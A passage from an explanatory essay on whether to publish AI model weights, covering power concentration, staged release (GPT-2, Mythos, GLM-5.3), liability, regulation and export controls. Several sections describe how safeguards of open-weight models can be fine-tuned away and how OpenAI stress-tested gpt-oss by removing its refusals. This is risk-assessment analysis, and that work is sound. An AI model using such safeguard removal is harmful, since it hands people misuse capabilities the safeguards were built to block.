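A company that controls access to its model can shut out critics and competitors as well as criminals. Seger and colleagues value this control because it limits misuse, but many advocates of open models consider it the main objection to restricted access.

The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a handful of companies could decide what knowledge and expression AI allows. If many employers or public bodies relied on the same closed model, they might also all wrongly reject the same people. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, a report from the think tank New America, add that closed models confine expertise to the companies and the people they give access to. GitHub argues that when more people learn by working on open models, public agencies can more easily hire staff who can regulate AI. On this view, openness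 helps governance more than the GovAI report suggests, although the report also mentions regulators among those who could benefit from a larger pool of talent.

The argument has grown more prominent as models have improved. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that an institution that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the frontier's governor. Good intentions, he writes, "are not a governance system". A letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes the related argument that open weights would encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they depend on. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models because it offers them on its cloud service.

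Konwinski and the GovAI report agree that a private company should not settle such questions alone, but they differ over the remedy. Publishing the weights immediately takes future control of the model away from the company and everyone else, including an elected government that later wants to stop some use of it. Public oversight could limit both misuse and corporate power, if it worked. A multistakeholder body that allocated research access would address part of the complaint from advocates of open release, because the company could no longer cut off a critic on its own. But it would not give anyone the independence that comes with having a copy on their own machine.

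Other critics doubt that open weights do much to weaken the large companies. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2023 that even the most open AI does not give people the resources to build a model from scratch. They also accused some developers of "openwashing", which Trivedi and Meysenburg explain as claiming credit for openness while keeping access closed in practice.

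Seger and colleagues take up this criticism and describe how a large company can gain from giving a model away. Outside developers improve the model for free, the company uses the improvements in its own products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. AI Now Institute's *The Openness Imperative* (2024) likewise warns against openness as a "fake veneer" for the consolidation of big technology companies. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputes that open models have broken up the industry's oligopoly.

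The history of software supports both sides. The Center for Democracy & Technology concedes that Google strengthened its own position with open-source phone and browser software, but thinks Apple and Microsoft would be much more entrenched today without competition from Google and the phone makers that used its software. Open source shifted power between large companies and let smaller ones compete, but it did not spread power very widely.

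None of this makes closed models better at spreading power. Trivedi and Meysenburg accept that openness alone cannot democratize AI, but they consider open models well suited to a publicly controlled alternative. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build on models but not among suppliers of chips and computing power. Users of open weights can therefore depend less on one company's permission but still rely on a few others for hardware.

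### Seger's later views

Seger left GovAI to become director of digital policy at Demos, a London think tank. In the Carnegie Council interview from that period, she rejected the ideas that a model must be fully open or fully closed, that one rule must apply to all models, and that a decision to keep a model closed must be permanent. She thought the best argument for corporate control was that a government could more easily regulate a dangerous technology held by three or four companies, but added, "I don't know that I buy that argument". She preferred strict safety evaluations, which large companies could afford, for the most advanced models and lighter treatment for smaller developers trying to catch up.

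In July 2024 she co-wrote a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which said that the ideological conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. The conflict had returned by October 2026, when MIT Technology Review described a public fight, with large commercial interests at stake, between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who urges caution.

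Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. This is Newsroom America's paraphrase, so her exact words may have been more qualified. Her remark is consistent with the 2023 report, which also gave good reasons to spread influence over AI and opposed publication only for some models. But the benefit she put first is the one that the report's alternatives to publishing weights are least able to provide while companies still decide who gets access.

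## What developers and governments did about the recommendations

Developers and governments have since done several things that resemble the report's recommendations, but not necessarily because of the report. OpenAI had staged the release of its language model GPT-2 four years before the report came out. Baptista and Chen pointed out that when Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights in August 2026, its announcement echoed Anthropic's program for Mythos.

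### How staged release is meant to work

Seger and colleagues describe a staged release in which a developer first offers a small version of a model through an API. The developer watches how people use and misuse it, studies the effects, and adds any protections needed. It offers a larger version only after these steps, and only if that seems safe. By the last stage, it should have a fair idea of what people would do with the weights.

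Seger and colleagues treat a long list of fixes before publication as "a solid indication" that publishing the weights would lead to misuse. Adding another filter is ordinary maintenance for a hosted product, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can get round the filter.

A trial without incidents is harder to interpret, because people who use an API know that the developer can watch them, and those with the worst intentions may wait until they can download the weights. A small version of a model may also lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous.

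Staging also has drawbacks. Competitors can take the market while a cautious developer waits, unless regulation makes the whole industry follow the same procedure. Users get the benefits of the model later.

### GPT-2, Mythos and GLM-5.3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime it worked with outside researchers on ways to detect the model's text, the sort of study the report recommends between stages. But at each stage OpenAI released downloadable weights rather than API access, so it could not have reversed any of the releases. By August it also no longer controlled when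 a model of that size became available, because two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model that month.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos was a different kind of decision, since the company had no plan to publish the weights. *Model Panic*, an article from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and could chain several exploits together on its own. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing. By August the public could use Fable 5, while vetted organizations could get Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen describe as the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed.

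This is the structured access that Seger and colleagues recommend as an alternative to open release. It works only because Anthropic keeps the weights. If they were public, anyone could turn the public version into the restricted one. But Anthropic chose the recipients itself, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted an independent body to allocate research access.

GLM-5.3 is the most relevant of the three to the report's question, because Z.ai meant to publish a model that it considered dangerous enough to delay. Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments during the two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Moonshot AI had also announced Kimi K3 about ten days before it planned to release the weights (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). But Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety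 consultancy, told Reuters that Z.ai was, to his knowledge, the first Chinese lab to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds.

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. It then published the full weights, so it could not enforce these protections on anyone who downloaded the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used it. Under the report's test, the need for so many protections was a reason not to publish the weights.

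When safeguards are this easy to remove, Seger and colleagues think it is often better for a model to lack the dangerous ability. Their example is Stability AI, which responded to the weakness of Stable Diffusion's filter by removing inappropriate images from the training data of later versions. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, and wrote in the model card that the ability "developed faster than we expected". The same page shows about 410,000 downloads in one month and links to 37 compressed versions of the model.

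Z.ai followed the advice to test before publishing and to widen access in steps, though the steps were very short. It had also announced roughly when it would publish before it finished the tests, so the tests were unlikely to lead it to withhold the model.

### Tests of altered models and standards for release

The report recommended giving testers fine-tuning access before release, so they could find out what other people might turn a model into. At least one large developer, OpenAI, has done this. Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained away its refusals, then trained it further on biology and cybersecurity tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the method.

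The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open-weight models measures marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues had found missing from the GovAI report. But such a test shows only what one team could get out of a model with the methods available at the time, and others can apply better methods to the weights later.

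Not every developer reports results for versions of its model with the refusals trained away. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 compares the model with its rivals on 16 benchmarks but includes no such results. Uren mentions research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly remove the safeguards of open-weight models, so tests of the unaltered model are little help in judging what a determined attacker could do with it.

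Standards have developed more slowly. Seger and colleagues asked for rules on when a developer should release each component of a model, based on what people can do with different combinations of components. Two standards from 2024 classify releases by openness instead. The Model Openness Framework ranks a release by how many components the developer publishes, and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires weights, code and detailed information about the training data. Neither assesses whether a release is safe, so a dangerous model could earn the framework's top rank.

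The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits that the report had named as a possible author of standards, came closer to what the report recommended. Its guidance of October 2023 advised developers of the most advanced models to start with staged rollouts and restricted access. But the guidance appeared less than a month after the report, so work on it had probably already begun. It is voluntary, and its advice varies by the type of model and release rather than by component.

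### Liability or regulation

Seger and colleagues doubted that developers would adopt such measures on their own and considered two ways governments could intervene, liability law and regulation. Under liability law, victims could sue a developer for harm that it should have foreseen or could have avoided with due care. This would give developers a reason to test their models thoroughly and to keep the ability to limit harm after release. Regulation could require tests and reports before release, give government auditors access, and set the conditions under which a developer may publish weights.

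| | Liability | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After harm has occurred, though the threat may deter earlier | Before release, for instance through licences |
| Main advantage | More flexible and usually less of a burden | Can stop an irreversible release |
| Main weakness | Hard to prove who caused the harm, especially when a criminal intervenes | Costs more to comply with, and industry may capture the regulator |

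The report treats liability as a complement to regulation. By the report's reasoning, liability alone seems insufficient, because a court that awards damages after a disaster cannot recall the weights. Attacks that use a private copy are also hard to trace to a particular model.

The legal precedent the report offers is also weaker than it appears. A footnote cites *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, in which a federal trial court held that gun manufacturers could be responsible for failing to keep their products from likely criminals. In 2001 New York's highest court found that the manufacturers owed the victims no such duty, and the federal appeals court threw out the verdict. A developer that is sued over a stranger's misuse of its weights could cite that outcome in its defense.

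### What governments decided

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, ran the consultation on open weights to which GitHub and the Center for Democracy & Technology responded. In July it reported that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. This is close to the GovAI report's case-by-case approach, except that it makes the government responsible for monitoring the risks and leaves developers free to release weights in the meantime.

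The European Union went further with its AI Act. The Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. These duties took effect in August 2025.

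The law therefore favours openness in ordinary models but does not excuse the most powerful models from its rules because they are open, much as Seger and colleagues wanted. It also applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but this would not affect copies of published weights that people already have.

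American policy moved toward promoting open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the United States to have leading open models and left the choice between open and closed release to the developer, but it also provided for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

US officials became more cautious about powerful models in 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes a June order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In August the White House showed companies how the review would work. It would be voluntary and exclude open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that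 the plan covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

This is nearly the reverse of what the report advised. The government reviews models that their developers could still restrict or switch off, but exempts those that nobody can withdraw. The exemption is easier to defend while the best American models are closed, and would make much less sense if an American company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, questioned which models it covers.

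Formal licensing of weights could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections.

### Export controls

The debate over export controls shows how little a government can do once weights are public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of very large closed models. It left out open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. A closed model's weights can still be worth protecting from a rival state, so *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, goes too far when it calls the rule largely symbolic because of this omission. But under the rule,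 a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, though not to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. According to Lawfare, the United States had applied such controls to the chips that train models, but never to a model itself. The day after the order, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's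 AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Such an order can shut down a hosted model within hours, but it has no comparable effect on one whose weights have been published.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Schiffer thinks these controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI (*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, 2026).

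The US government has also considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts American exports to the companies on it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July officials threatened to use the list against companies that trained their models on the outputs of American ones. As of mid-October they had not done so, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A few days later the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies, partly because it could send data to servers in China, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (CyberScoop, 2026). These measures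 deal with copying and data security, and none of them sets conditions for publishing a dangerous model.

China has not settled its policy either. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Uren cites reports that Beijing was considering its own export controls on new open-weight models.

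### If someone else will publish anyway

Restraint costs a developer money and delays its users, and it may achieve little if a competitor publishes a similar model a few months later. R Street makes this objection using Mythos as its example, asking whether limiting access to one model controls the dangerous ability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to find another way.

R Street replies that the ability spread within weeks. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. Aisle likened this to sending "a thousand adequate detectives" over all of the ground instead of relying on a single star investigator to pick the right spot. R Street adds that restrictions do harm even when they fail. During the 18 days when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable, customers had a reason to switch to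 cheap Chinese models and to doubt that American ones would stay available.

The evidence from Vidoc and Aisle is less decisive than it sounds. A flaw in a program is easier to find once someone has announced that a powerful model found serious ones there. Finding flaws is also only part of an attack, and open-weight models took about five months to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. If older models could do everything that mattered, the marginal risk of publishing a new one would be small, and no one would need to withhold it under the report's recommendations.

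Five months is still a short time, so the benefit depends heavily on how quickly defenders use it to find and repair flaws. Uren notes that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July, probably found with AI tools, after Anthropic and OpenAI had given security firms access to their best models. A similar delay would do much less against biological weapons. But the words "at least initially" were meant to gain time. Seger and colleagues expected some models to become safe to publish as society grew more resilient.

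*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* also recognized that a cautious company could lose business to its rivals, so it recommended rules for the whole industry. National rules cannot fully solve this problem when most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes an American ban for that reason. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He argues that if both countries had leading open models, they could more easily agree on common standards, because each would be giving up something similar.

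That agreement does not exist, and subsidizing more powerful open models to reach it could add to the danger if the talks failed. Z.ai's two-week delay is at least a sign that caution can spread between competitors in different countries. Wagner saw the delay as a version of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics", one that treats openness as an asset. The delay was also much shorter than OpenAI's for GPT-2, a far weaker model.
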